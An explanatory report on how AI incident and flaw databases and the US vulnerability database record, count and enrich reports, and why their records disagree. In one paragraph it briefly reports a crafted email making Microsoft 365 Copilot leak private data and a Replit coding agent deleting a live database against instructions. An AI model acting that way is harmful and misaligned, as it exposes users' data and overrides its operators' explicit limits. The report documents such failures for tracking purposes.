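# Keeping AI incident and flaw databases accurate as reports multiply

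## What AI incident and flaw databases record

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributed to harm. An AI flaw database collects weaknesses in AI systems that could cause harm, whether or not they have done so yet. Both follow a practice from older industries. Aviation investigators archive crashes and near misses to help prevent similar ones, and the software industry has kept a common list of security weaknesses since 1999. AI had nothing similar when Sean McGregor began collecting its failures in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that companies were repeating mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them.

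Several organisations now keep records of AI incidents and flaws. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three public incident databases in September 2026 and counted 9,001 distinct incidents since 2016 after merging duplicates. Most of these entries are based on news articles, which contradict one another, come out late and retell the same event for years.

### From a news article to a finished record

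On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent, a strong form of pepper spray, discharged inside an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. Fortune (2018) reported that day that the can had fallen off a shelf, that about two dozen employees were in hospital and that more than 50 had fallen ill. The next day, *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018) reported that investigators had instead found that an automated machine punctured the can. It also reported that 24 workers, one in critical condition, had gone to five hospitals and that another 30 had received treatment at the scene.

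Each of these articles is a *report*, one account of an event. A *record* is a database's entry for the event, and it may draw on many reports. In the AI Incident Database (AIID), which McGregor started, the warehouse accident is Incident 2 and has 17 reports.

The 17 reports on the AI Incident Database page for the incident disagree about the cause and the number of people affected. Two open with identical wording, saying that at least 17 employees went to hospital after a can fell off a shelf. Most of the others say that a robot or an automated machine tore the can and that 24 people went to hospital. One says that a worker was in critical condition and "another 54" needed treatment, which would make 55, but the same article later gives a total of 54, as the extract in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) shows. The figures 24 and 54 are both right, because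 54 people were treated in total, 24 of them in hospital. The figure of 17 was probably an early count.

The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Warehouse workers* page includes the 24 workers hospitalized after a robot punctured the can, but omits the other 30. Each record also has structured fields below its summary. For this one, annotators entered the exact date, no deaths, and workplace safety law as the law at issue. They entered "unknown" or "unclear" for the nature of the problem, the type of physical system and the machine's level of autonomy. The missing autonomy level matters because the machine's autonomy is a large part of what would make this an AI incident rather than an ordinary industrial accident.

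### Incidents, hazards, flaws and vulnerabilities

The warehouse accident is an *AI incident*, an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm. Databases define the term differently, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AIID accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so a close call can qualify. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires that harm has happened: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Legal definitions of "serious" incidents are mostly narrower still.

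The OECD uses a separate term, *AI hazard*, for events that could plausibly lead to such harm but have not. In November 2026, its news monitor, *AIM*, listed a warning from Bulgaria's ombudsman as a hazard. The warning was about a bill that would let an automated system flag medical disability decisions for review, and nobody had yet lost a payment.

A *flaw* is a property of a system, not an event. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reproduces a typical entry, in which a language model that rates text as positive or negative gives the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" biased ratings that depend on the country. Anyone can repeat the test, which needs no attacker, and the entry names no victim.

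A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything malicious. In July, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classes the first as a demonstrated weakness, since no source documents harm to a customer, and the second as realised harm. Counting both as "incidents" gives a total that is hard to interpret.

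### The main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Members of the public send in links, and human editors decide whether each one belongs to an existing incident, starts a new one or falls outside the database's scope. In spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents, drawn from 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Most contributors pass on articles they have read rather than searching systematically. Between May and July the editors added another 148 incident numbers, up to 1618, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. A page on the database now lists an Incident 1803, but that number is an identifier and does not show how many incidents the database holds.

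The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) runs on software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. A commercial news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". AIM takes the events with an AI theme, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
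3. The models then label every article in an event separately. If the articles disagree with the event's label, the commonest label among them wins.
4. Another model writes the title, summary, country, type of harm, severity and other fields from three articles in highly ranked outlets.
5. Software finds the ten existing summaries closest in meaning to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with it. If none does, AIM gains a new entry.

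Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AIM as of spring 2026. The *AIM* page showed a combined total of about 17,629 in mid-September and about 18,935 by 10 November, an increase of roughly 23 a day between those dates.

AIM is more than ten times the size of the AIID, but much of the gap comes from how they count. AIM includes hazards, and it gathers articles for only four days after an event, so the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. After removing entries without harm and merging duplicates, Allmendinger and colleagues had 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone. The other 2,872 came from the AIID and a third database, the AIAAIC Repository.

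People curate AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) by hand from public sources. As its name suggests, it covers disputes as well as harms, and includes automation that many would not call AI. Its entries are dated only to the month or year.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to classify them by risk, cause, type of harm and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page, the tracker contains 1,600 classified incidents, and the team has spot-checked the labels but not completed a systematic validation. A pilot study in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with expert reviewers at classifying incidents.

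Flaw databases are much smaller than incident databases. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) relies on submissions from volunteers. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site, with no vulnerability entry later than 2023. AVID uses "vulnerability" loosely, with categories that cover ethics and performance as well as security.

The company Enkrypt AI hosts the newest of the group, the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers only AI agents, meaning systems that act through tools or with delegated authority. Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records on 5 September 2026. Each record has a source that the curators fetched and a verbatim sentence from it. The curators quarantined another 52 leads that failed this test and excluded them from all the counts. Only 184 records involve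 realised harm, while 285 are disclosed weaknesses or research demonstrations, so AIR is at least as much a flaw database as an incident database.

### How software security divides the work

Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) page describes the project as "CVE for agent incidents". The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, so that a vendor's warning, a scanning tool and a research paper can all refer to the same vulnerability. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the programme with government funding.

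Someone who finds a weakness reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers. The CNA is often the company that makes the product, but it can also be a security firm, an open-source project or a government agency. It decides whether the problem is a vulnerability and whether it already has an identifier. If it is a vulnerability without one, the CNA assigns an identifier and publishes a short record with a description, the affected product and a link to more information.

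The CVE programme itself keeps the combined list and sets the rules that the CNAs follow. It does not investigate each weakness.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then adds structured details to the published record, a step called enrichment. Analysts give the vulnerability a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They name the affected products in a machine-readable form, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), and choose a type of weakness from a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CNAs can also supply some of these values. Companies use these details to check thousands of machines automatically against the list and decide what to patch first, so it mattered when the NVD fell behind and, in April 2026, stopped trying to analyse every entry.

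A single organization usually does all of this for an AI database. The AIID's editors accept the report, decide whether it is new, assign the number and write the description. AIM uses a chain of models to do the same. The MIT tracker comes closest to the NVD's role, because it adds classifications to records that others created.

AI has no equivalent of the CNAs, through which companies publish records about their own products. McGregor blames liability. A written account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, whereas governments and companies have decades of practice in sharing security weaknesses. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, the companies had reported fewer than 2%. AI databases therefore depend more on outsiders' accounts than CVE does.

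### Five tests of accuracy

Nobody knows what share of AI harm reaches these databases. Mengesha and colleagues think the share is small and skewed towards dramatic events reported in English. Accuracy is whether the records a database holds are correct, which is narrower than coverage and easier to test. It has five parts, and a database can do well on one and badly on another.

A database should have *one record per event*. To test this, reviewers can draw a sample and look both for events with several records and for records that lump several events together. Everyone who counts incidents depends on it, including the policymakers whom AIM is meant to serve. The errors can be large. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles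 about the problem, three individual cases remained. (Rules for counting a failure that recurs are a separate difficulty.)

The *fields should be correct*, meaning that a careful reader of the sources would enter the same values. Safety teams planning tests around past failures, journalists checking stories, and companies named in records all rely on this. Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. In November 2026 the OECD monitor carried an entry on cybercrime in Hyderabad with two machine-written texts that contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The summary described attacks "resulting in significant financial fraud", while the explanation beneath it classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

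*Complete fields* matter most to people who filter and compare records, such as an insurer looking for incidents at one level of autonomy or a researcher sorting by cause. The measure is the share of records with a usable value in each field, with "unknown" counted separately from a blank. Krawczyk and colleagues found that the AIID's basic fields (title, date, deployer, harmed parties) were filled in almost every record, while its optional classifications were filled inconsistently. A high share can be misleading because a language model will fill every field if asked, and "unknown", as in the bear-spray record, is better than a guess.

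*Timely publication* means a short delay between an event and its record. Security teams and regulators need this because a warning is most useful before the failure recurs. Measuring the delay takes at least three dates (when the harm began, when the first report appeared and when the record went online), but databases often publish only one. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the start of the harm with the date under which a database lists the incident, where they had both. The listing date was a median of 117 days later, and at least 485 days later for a quarter of incidents. Some of this gap arises because harms can take years to surface, but it can still distort research. The team wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it happened. If they had used listing dates throughout, they would have credited companies with advance warning in 106 cases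 where the warning came after the harm had begun.

The last property is *comparability over time*, which means that a count or category from 2023 should mean the same as one from 2026. Governments need it to tell whether harm is rising, but it is probably the hardest property to achieve, because improving a database's methods can make new entries inconsistent with old ones. AIM switched from older machine-learning methods to language models in November 2024, and the OECD has been relabelling earlier entries to match. People's choices about where to look also affect the counts. In mid-2026 the AIID gained a cluster of records about AI-generated political videos in Kosovo because Atherton had noticed coverage of the country's election and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurred there.

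## How the US vulnerability database fell behind

Until April 2026 NIST aimed to enrich every record in the NVD, but it had almost no spare capacity even before its backlog began. NIST's figures imply that its analysts had never enriched more than about 29,000 records in a year before 2025. CNAs published 28,312 records in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the CVE programme's files. Analysts working at their best rate could keep up with new records, but they could not have caught up quickly after an interruption.

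### The slowdown of 2024

On 13 February 2024, NIST announced that it was setting up a consortium to improve the database and that there would be "some temporary delays in analysis efforts" (*NVD News* archive). Alrich (2025), in *Meanwhile, back at the NVD*, dates the interruption to the day before, when the NVD stopped reliably adding machine-readable product names to new records. In April, NIST acknowledged a growing backlog and blamed the rising number of vulnerabilities and "a change in interagency support". According to Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026), a funding disruption caused the backlog, and at the worst point three-quarters of submitted records went unprocessed.

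On 8 May the CVE programme began using a new version of its record format, and NIST's systems could not process records in that format for six days, which added to the delay. At the end of May NIST announced a contract for extra help and said it expected to return to its old pace within a few months. It also expected to clear the backlog by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, with help from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

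NIST missed that date. In November it said it had a full team of analysts and was handling all incoming records. It had also dealt with every backlogged entry from CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of weaknesses that attackers have already used. But it called its estimate for clearing the rest "optimistic". Outside organisations were supplying details for the backlogged records in a format NIST could not import efficiently, so it had to build new software to process them. Alrich estimated that about 22,000 of the roughly 40,000 records created in 2024 still had no product names at the end of December.

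By March 2025 NIST was processing new records at roughly its old pace. But the backlog was still growing because submissions had risen by 32% in 2024, according to an update on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page. Two weeks later NIST began setting aside pre-2018 records that were waiting for further work, labelling them "Deferred". It had labelled more than 20,000 records when Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Defers Pre-2018 CVEs to Tackle Growing Vulnerability Backlog* appeared, and a year later the total was 94,546.

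The deferral did little to reduce the backlog of newer records. In 2026 NIST moved the deferred records to a category called "Modified After Enrichment", which implies that analysts had already enriched them and that someone had changed them since. So the work NIST gave up in 2025 was mostly rechecking, and records from 2024 with no enrichment at all stayed in the queue. Some were misleadingly marked "undergoing analysis". The security company Socket (2025) pointed out that many records with that label had kept it for over a year without a severity score, a weakness type or a product name.

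### Why a record year did not help

NIST (2026) reported that its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. That would have covered all the records CNAs published in either 2023 or 2024, but CNAs published about 48,000 in 2025.

The arithmetic is simple:

*backlog next year = backlog now + arrivals − records enriched*

If the backlog was about 22,000 records at the end of 2024, then 48,000 arrivals and 42,000 enriched records in 2025 would have raised it to 28,000. Extending the calculation to mid-April 2026, using actual arrivals and assuming enrichment continued at the 2025 rate, gives about 33,200. On 14 April, the NVD's public dashboard listed 32,495 records awaiting analysis and 1,042 undergoing it, or 33,537 in all, according to *NVD Gives Up* (Jericho, 2026). The match is partly luck, since the starting figure was an estimate and NIST's total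 for 2025 may include some old records that were analyzed again. Still, this simple sum is enough to explain the backlog.

Even a record year left the queue longer than before, because the backlog grows whenever arrivals exceed output, however good the output is. It also grows by the whole of the difference, so a modest rise in arrivals can multiply the yearly increase. With a starting backlog of 28,000 and output fixed at the 2025 level, one year looks like this:

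| Arrivals | Records enriched | Growth in backlog | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 42,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 |
| 64,000 | 42,000 | 22,000 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 42,000 | 58,000 | 86,000 |

The middle row has arrivals up by a third, which makes the backlog grow almost four times as fast. This was roughly NIST's position in early 2026, when it reported that submissions in the first three months were nearly a third higher than a year before. (Epoch AI's counts of published records give a rise of 23% for the same months. The two may be counting different things.)

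The last row turned out to be too low. CVE records for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), and Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 106,057 by the end of that month. Most of the increase came after the spring. CNAs published 4,275 records in January and 17,223 in November. At its 2025 pace of 3,500 records a month, NIST could handle about one in five of November's records.

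FIRST, an association of security response teams, had to raise its median forecast for 2026 from 59,427 CVEs in February to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*. FIRST's researchers attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report vulnerabilities rather than a broad decline in software quality. AI is a large part of that change. Epoch AI marks a jump in reports around 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic said that by 22 May the model had helped identify more than ten thousand bugs of high or critical severity, many of them not yet public. Changes in record-keeping also raise the totals. The Linux project became a CNA in February 2024 and began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes, which increased the counts for 2024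 and 2025 without any change in the software.

NIST reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, but that figure is hard to reproduce. The Stack (2021) counted 19,249 CVEs in 2020, which would make the rise about 150%. Epoch AI's lower count for that year, 14,287, would make it about 235%. NIST may have meant that submissions in 2025 were 263% *of* the 2020 level, a rise of 163%, which is close to the result from The Stack's count. On any of these figures, volume more than doubled in five years.

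### The policy of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich everything. Its analysts now give priority to three groups of vulnerabilities, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* sets out in full:

1. those in CISA's KEV catalogue;
2. those in software that the US federal government uses;
3. those in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it. This includes operating systems, web browsers, login and identity systems, security and network-monitoring tools, backup software, and some of the libraries on which these depend.

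All other CVE records still appear in the NVD, but with the status "Not Scheduled". NIST gave the same status to the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 and said it would consider those records "as resources allow", using the new criteria. The backlog contained nothing from the KEV catalogue, because NIST had always handled those entries first. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to prioritise a particular record, but NIST has set no deadline for answering.

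NIST also dropped two routine tasks. It used to give every vulnerability its own severity score, even if the CNA had already supplied one, but no longer does so routinely. It also used to re-analyse every enriched record that somebody later modified. Now it does this only if it knows of a change that materially affects the enrichment, or if a user asks. An important change can therefore go unreviewed if nobody notices that it matters.

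The policy reduces the number of records entering the queue without changing how fast analysts process them. Whether the reduction is large enough depends on how many new records fall into the three groups. If CNAs keep publishing at November's rate, about 207,000 records a year, analysts working at their 2025 pace can keep up only if no more than a fifth of those records qualify. Outsiders cannot easily work out the real share because NIST has not released an exact list of the products it will cover, as Jericho, a security blogger who has worked on vulnerability databases, complained.

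### How large the backlog is now

The new labels made the backlog look smaller. Between 14 and 15 April, the number of records waiting for enrichment fell from 32,495 to 3,255 because about 29,200 moved to "Not Scheduled". Together with the 94,546 records that NIST had deferred in 2025, that category then held 123,755.

That total then shrank too, to 46,788 by 7 May. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, asked where the other 76,967 records had gone. NIST had probably moved them to "Modified After Enrichment". It had announced in April that it would move the deferred records there in batches, and the total fell in steps of 19,000 to 20,000. If that is right, there were between 29,000 and 47,000 records in early May that NIST had never enriched. The range is wide because nobody outside NIST can tell how many of the 46,788 were deferred records still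 waiting to move and how many were new.

NIST had announced no later figure for the backlog by early December, but a rough estimate is possible. CNAs published about 86,000 records from May to November, and analysts working at their 2025 pace would have enriched about 24,500 of them. Adding the remaining 61,000 or so to the earlier unenriched records gives a total of roughly 90,000 to 110,000 that NIST has never enriched. This estimate could be far off if the analysts' pace has changed.

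The share of new records with a severity score from the NVD itself fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth in July 2026, according to Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*. Poleg attributes this to steady output while volume tripled, but that would have left the share at around a quarter or a third. On Epoch AI's monthly counts, the number of records with an NVD score roughly halved, from about 2,300 in January 2024 to about 1,200 in July 2026. Much of that drop is probably due to the new policy, under which NIST no longer scores a record if the CNA has done so. A record can now be fully enriched without an NVD score, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the NVD is enriching records more slowly.

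### What users lose

The most damaging gap is an empty product field. If a record doesn't name the affected product in a form that a company's scanning software can read, the scan misses the vulnerability and the vulnerable machine appears safe.

A missing severity score makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Cisco Talos (2024), a security research group, noted that eight of the ten vulnerabilities attackers exploited most in 2023 had scores of 9.3 or higher, so a team that sorts by score will usually reach the dangerous ones early. It cited a backdoor in the xz compression tool as an example of the slowdown's effects. The NVD's record for the backdoor still had no weakness type on 10 April 2024.

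Most new records still get a score without the NVD. Of the 17,223 records that CNAs published in November 2026, only 1,493, or 9%, had no score from either the CNA or another authorised publisher. For the rest, users have lost the NVD's score as a second opinion. This loss matters when the first score comes from the company that made the product, especially as scorers often disagree about the same vulnerability. The gap in product data has also narrowed a little. Since June 2026 the NVD has passed on any lists of affected products that CNAs include in their records.

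### Arguments over the new policy

Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, defended the change at the VulnCon security conference on the day it took effect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), he argued that the NVD could not keep up with its current methods and should spend its effort on the vulnerabilities that matter. Data on attacks support setting such priorities. The security company VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, and its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that additions to the list equalled 1.4% of the CVE records published in the first half of 2026, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% on the previous six months while CVE publications rose by about 44%, so most of the extra records describe weaknesses that nobody is known to have attacked.

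Just Security's essay makes the fullest case against the policy. Large companies can buy the missing details from commercial suppliers or work them out themselves. A rural hospital or a small town often cannot, so a thinner public database widens the gap between them. Vendors, insurers and researchers also lose a common reference, because each will get the missing details from a different source. The essay compares reliance on the KEV catalogue to calling a lifeguard after someone has drowned. That criticism is fair for the catalogue, which lists only weaknesses that attackers have already used, but the other two priority groups can include weaknesses that have not been attacked. A better objection is that those two groups are based on what software the US government runs and what an executive order calls critical, so a flaw in specialist hospital software could fall outside all three.

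The critics want Congress to fund several times as many analysts. Just Security puts the NVD's staff at 21 analysts, who each handled an average of 2,000 records in 2025, or about one per working hour. The shortfall that year was 6,000 records, so by a rough estimate three more analysts of average speed would have stopped the backlog from growing, while keeping up with the volume of November 2026 would take more than 80 extra. The critics therefore have a strong case about the years in which the backlog built up. Their remedy looks much weaker now, because volume quadrupled between January and November 2026 and no agency can hire and train people that quickly. NIST describes the policy as a way to stabilise the programme while it develops automated systems. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency asked the public for ideas in August.

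### Which conditions AI databases share

AI incident databases handle far fewer reports. The AIID held 1,460 incidents in total in spring 2026, about as many as the CVE records that CNAs published every two and a half days that November. But its editors do more work on each incident than the NVD's analysts do on each CVE record, because they start from a link to a news article rather than a finished record. A small team doing this work could fall behind at a few thousand reports a year.

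AI databases also can't control how many reports they receive, and the number could jump as suddenly as it did for the NVD. A sudden jump is more likely for flaw databases, since a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities can presumably be used to search for flaws in other AI systems. Incident databases depend on how much journalists write and how many people send in links, and both will probably grow more steadily.

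The OECD's AIM has no queue because its language models fill in the fields immediately, but this makes its records less accurate. Overloaded analysts leave blank fields that anyone can count, whereas an automated system under the same load still produces complete records, in which wrong values look just like right ones. AIM's surplus entries about chatbots and self-harm, for example, did not show up as a backlog.

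Late enrichment does less harm for AI incidents than for software. Companies do not scan their machines against the AIID every night, so a month's delay in classifying a record mostly inconveniences researchers. Delays would do more harm in a flaw database that developers used to check their own systems, much as they do in the NVD.

AI databases would find the NVD's triage hard to copy. NIST can sort records before anyone has analysed them because CISA keeps a separate list of the vulnerabilities attackers are using, and because a government can find out what software it runs. Nothing similar exists for AI. The harm in an AI incident has usually already happened, and its severity is one of the things enrichment is supposed to establish. To put its most serious cases first, an AI database would need a quick estimate of severity when each report arrives, and would have to accept that some estimates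 will be wrong. It would also need to keep counting the records it set aside. NIST's queue fell by 90% in a day, although no analyst had enriched the records removed from it.

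## How vulnerability databases disagree about the same flaw

Since April 2026 the NVD has usually not added its own severity score when a CNA has provided one. This matters because researchers have found that the two scores often differ. Databases also disagree about affected versions, dates and other details. *Vulnerability Aspects Extraction and Discrepancies Detection across Heterogeneous Threat Intelligence* compared four large databases and found that they conflicted on seven aspects of the same flaws, including the product's name and the root cause.

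### Severity scores

A formula calculates a CVSS score from eight judgements, called metrics. They include whether the attacker can attack over the internet, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a victim has to do something, and how much damage follows. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or more are critical.

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared the metrics for 44,180 vulnerabilities that both the NVD and a CNA had scored by January 2025. For 194 of the 266 CNAs (73%), the median record differed from the NVD's on at least one metric. The final scores also differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 vulnerabilities they analysed in a later step. Oracle agreed with the NVD most closely among the large CNAs. VulDB, a vulnerability database that is also a CNA, typically differed on three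 of the eight metrics.

When software companies and the NVD disagree about a flaw's score, the companies score it roughly 0.3 points lower on average, which is weak evidence that they play down flaws in their own products. This estimate combines two figures from a regression by Zhang and colleagues, a baseline about 1.5 points below the NVD and a difference of about 1.2 points between software companies and other CNAs. Zhang and colleagues interpret the second figure as showing that companies score higher than the NVD, but it only shows that they score higher than other CNAs.

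The NVD compares other databases' CVSS v3.1 ratings with those of its own analysts, using samples of 40 records, or 320 metrics. VulDB matched the analysts on 227 metrics, or 70.9%, according to the NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026). VulnCheck matched them on 81.6% in the NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026). The NVD's top grade requires 95% agreement.

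A single organisation can also contradict itself. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of records to which a CNA had given identical descriptions. Microsoft had 291 such groups and gave different metrics within 207 of them. Some of these differences are legitimate, since Microsoft writes descriptions from templates and the same sentence can cover different weaknesses. But when the researchers also required the same weakness type and product, 75 of 159 groups still contained different metrics. The NVD's analysts were only slightly more consistent, giving different metrics within 62 of those groups. On Cisco's identically worded records, the NVD was much less consistent than Cisco, with metrics that varied within 61 of 138 groups compared with 8 for Cisco.

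In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate four flaws each from a set of eight. One was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a victim triggers by opening a malicious PDF. About 60% called this a local attack, because the faulty program runs on the victim's machine, and 40% called it a network attack, because the file usually arrives by email. Another flaw let an attacker plant code in a web page that runs when somebody visits. Only 58% thought this attack required any action by the victim, because the rest did not count visiting the page as an action.

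The "scope" metric records whether the damage spreads beyond the faulty component. Participants split about 60 to 40 on it for all five flaws where the team examined it. Agreement was close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect, and one participant compared people's opinions to coin tosses.

Nine months later, 59 volunteers from the group rated the same flaws again, and 68% changed a severity rating. Years of experience made no difference to how many metrics people got right. Consulting the official documentation helped, but about 30% had never read it. Wunder and colleagues had picked flaws and metrics that experts expected to cause trouble, so disagreement over an ordinary flaw is probably lower.

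Scores appear to have converged since. Zhang and colleagues found that in records from February 2025 to March 2026, the share of CNAs whose median record differed from the NVD's had fallen from 48% to 16%. (The earlier figure is 48% here, not 73%, because this comparison counts a record with no NVD score as an agreement.) Better descriptions may be part of the reason, since the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%.

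The NVD's backlog could have produced much of the same fall, though. As its analysts fell further behind, more records had only a CNA score, and each of those counted as an agreement. Now that the NVD has stopped routinely rescoring records, this measure could approach perfect agreement even if NVD analysts and CNAs would still score the same flaws differently.

### Affected versions and product names

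In 2012 the NVD's records for the Chrome browser listed almost every flaw in versions 2 to 12 as dating back to version 1. Nguyen and Massacci (2013) tested this against Chrome's source code in *The (Un)Reliability of NVD Vulnerable Versions Data*. For each flaw, they found the change that fixed it, noted which lines the fix had replaced, and searched for those lines in every version. They treated any version without those lines as unaffected.

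The method worked for 167 of the 539 records. Most of the others concerned outside components whose repairs did not appear in Chrome's own code history. Of the records it worked for, 134 (80%) listed the wrong versions. In one, the NVD listed versions 1 to 8, but the faulty code first appeared in version 3. *Cleaning the NVD* (Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2020) puts the error rate at roughly 25%, apparently by dividing 134 by all 539 records, which would count the 372 unchecked records as correct.

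The source of the version lists was unclear even then. NIST told Nguyen and Massacci that it took the lists from software companies, but the companies said they knew nothing about it.

Databases also disagree about software other than Chrome. *Towards the detection of inconsistencies in public security vulnerability reports* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that extracts software names and versions from ordinary text. Dong and colleagues ran it on 78,296 CVE entries and 70,569 linked reports from two decades and compared the results with the NVD's structured fields. Only about 60% of the texts matched exactly. The match rate doesn't show which source was right, but in case studies they confirmed that the NVD had listed too many versions for some flaws and too few for others.

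*VulCPE* (Jiang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined 244,819 NVD records and reported inconsistencies in 50.38% of the vendor names. About two-thirds of the variants it lists differ only in capital letters, so the problem is less serious than the figure suggests. The rest can still cause errors in a program that matches text exactly. The names "heimdal", "heimdalsecurity" and "heimdal_project" may or may not belong to one company, and products that Sun Microsystems made can appear under Sun or under Oracle, which bought it. About 15% of the records also apply only to a combination, such as an application running on a particular operating system, so a correct name is not always enough to tell whether a system is affected.

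### Wrong dates and missing credits

In November 2026 MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had inaccurate publication timestamps. It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). The figure applies to records that MITRE publishes as a CNA, which are a small part of the CVE list (86 of the 4,889 records in a mid-2026 census). Monthly totals for the whole programme are therefore probably sound, but nobody can use these timestamps to work out how quickly MITRE publishes or how long a record waited for enrichment.

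In March 2023 the CVE Program warned that records published before that year might have significant errors in their dates, and advised against using its download files for performance measures. In February 2026 the CVE Program (2026) converted the dates in its historical records to a common format. Software can read this format more easily, but reformatting a wrong date does not correct it. The conversion also changed a great many records at once, so anyone monitoring the list had to separate real updates from reformatted dates.

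*Never Emitted* (Syed, 2026) reports a census of finder credits, which name the person who found a flaw and are often lost altogether. GitHub, the code-hosting site, is a CNA. It collects these names, asks each person to accept the credit and displays it on a public page. Syed examined 238 CVE records that GitHub had published for flaws with a credited finder, and none contained the credit. All of them contained a severity score and a weakness type, which are just as optional. The credits were also missing from all 302 files that Syed retrieved from the advisories GitHub exports for other databases to copy.

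Across the census, 46.9% of records had credits. Most CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) either always include them or never do. The record format does not explain the missing credits, since the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation used free software to fill in the credits field on all 18 of its records.

Even when a CNA credits a researcher by name, the NVD omits the credit. Syed traced 43 credited records into the NVD and found that all 43 had lost the credit, because the NVD's format has no place for it. For an independent researcher, the credit may be the only lasting public evidence of the work.

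### What a scanner does with conflicting records

A vulnerability scanner lists the software on a machine and looks up each item in one or more databases. Suppose two databases describe the same flaw in a program. Database A lists versions 1 to 8 as affected and gives a severity score of 8.8, while Database B lists versions 3 to 8 and gives a score of 6.3.

The flaw is imaginary, but both conflicts come from real records. The version ranges are from the Chrome record above, where the source code supported the shorter range. The scores follow from the metrics that the NVD and VulDB gave CVE-2026-8112. The two databases agreed on how the attack works, but VulDB rated all three damage metrics low and the NVD rated them high.

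| Version on the machine | Scanner using database A | Scanner using database B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | High-severity alert | No alert |
| 5 | High-severity alert | Medium-severity alert |
| 9 | No alert | No alert |

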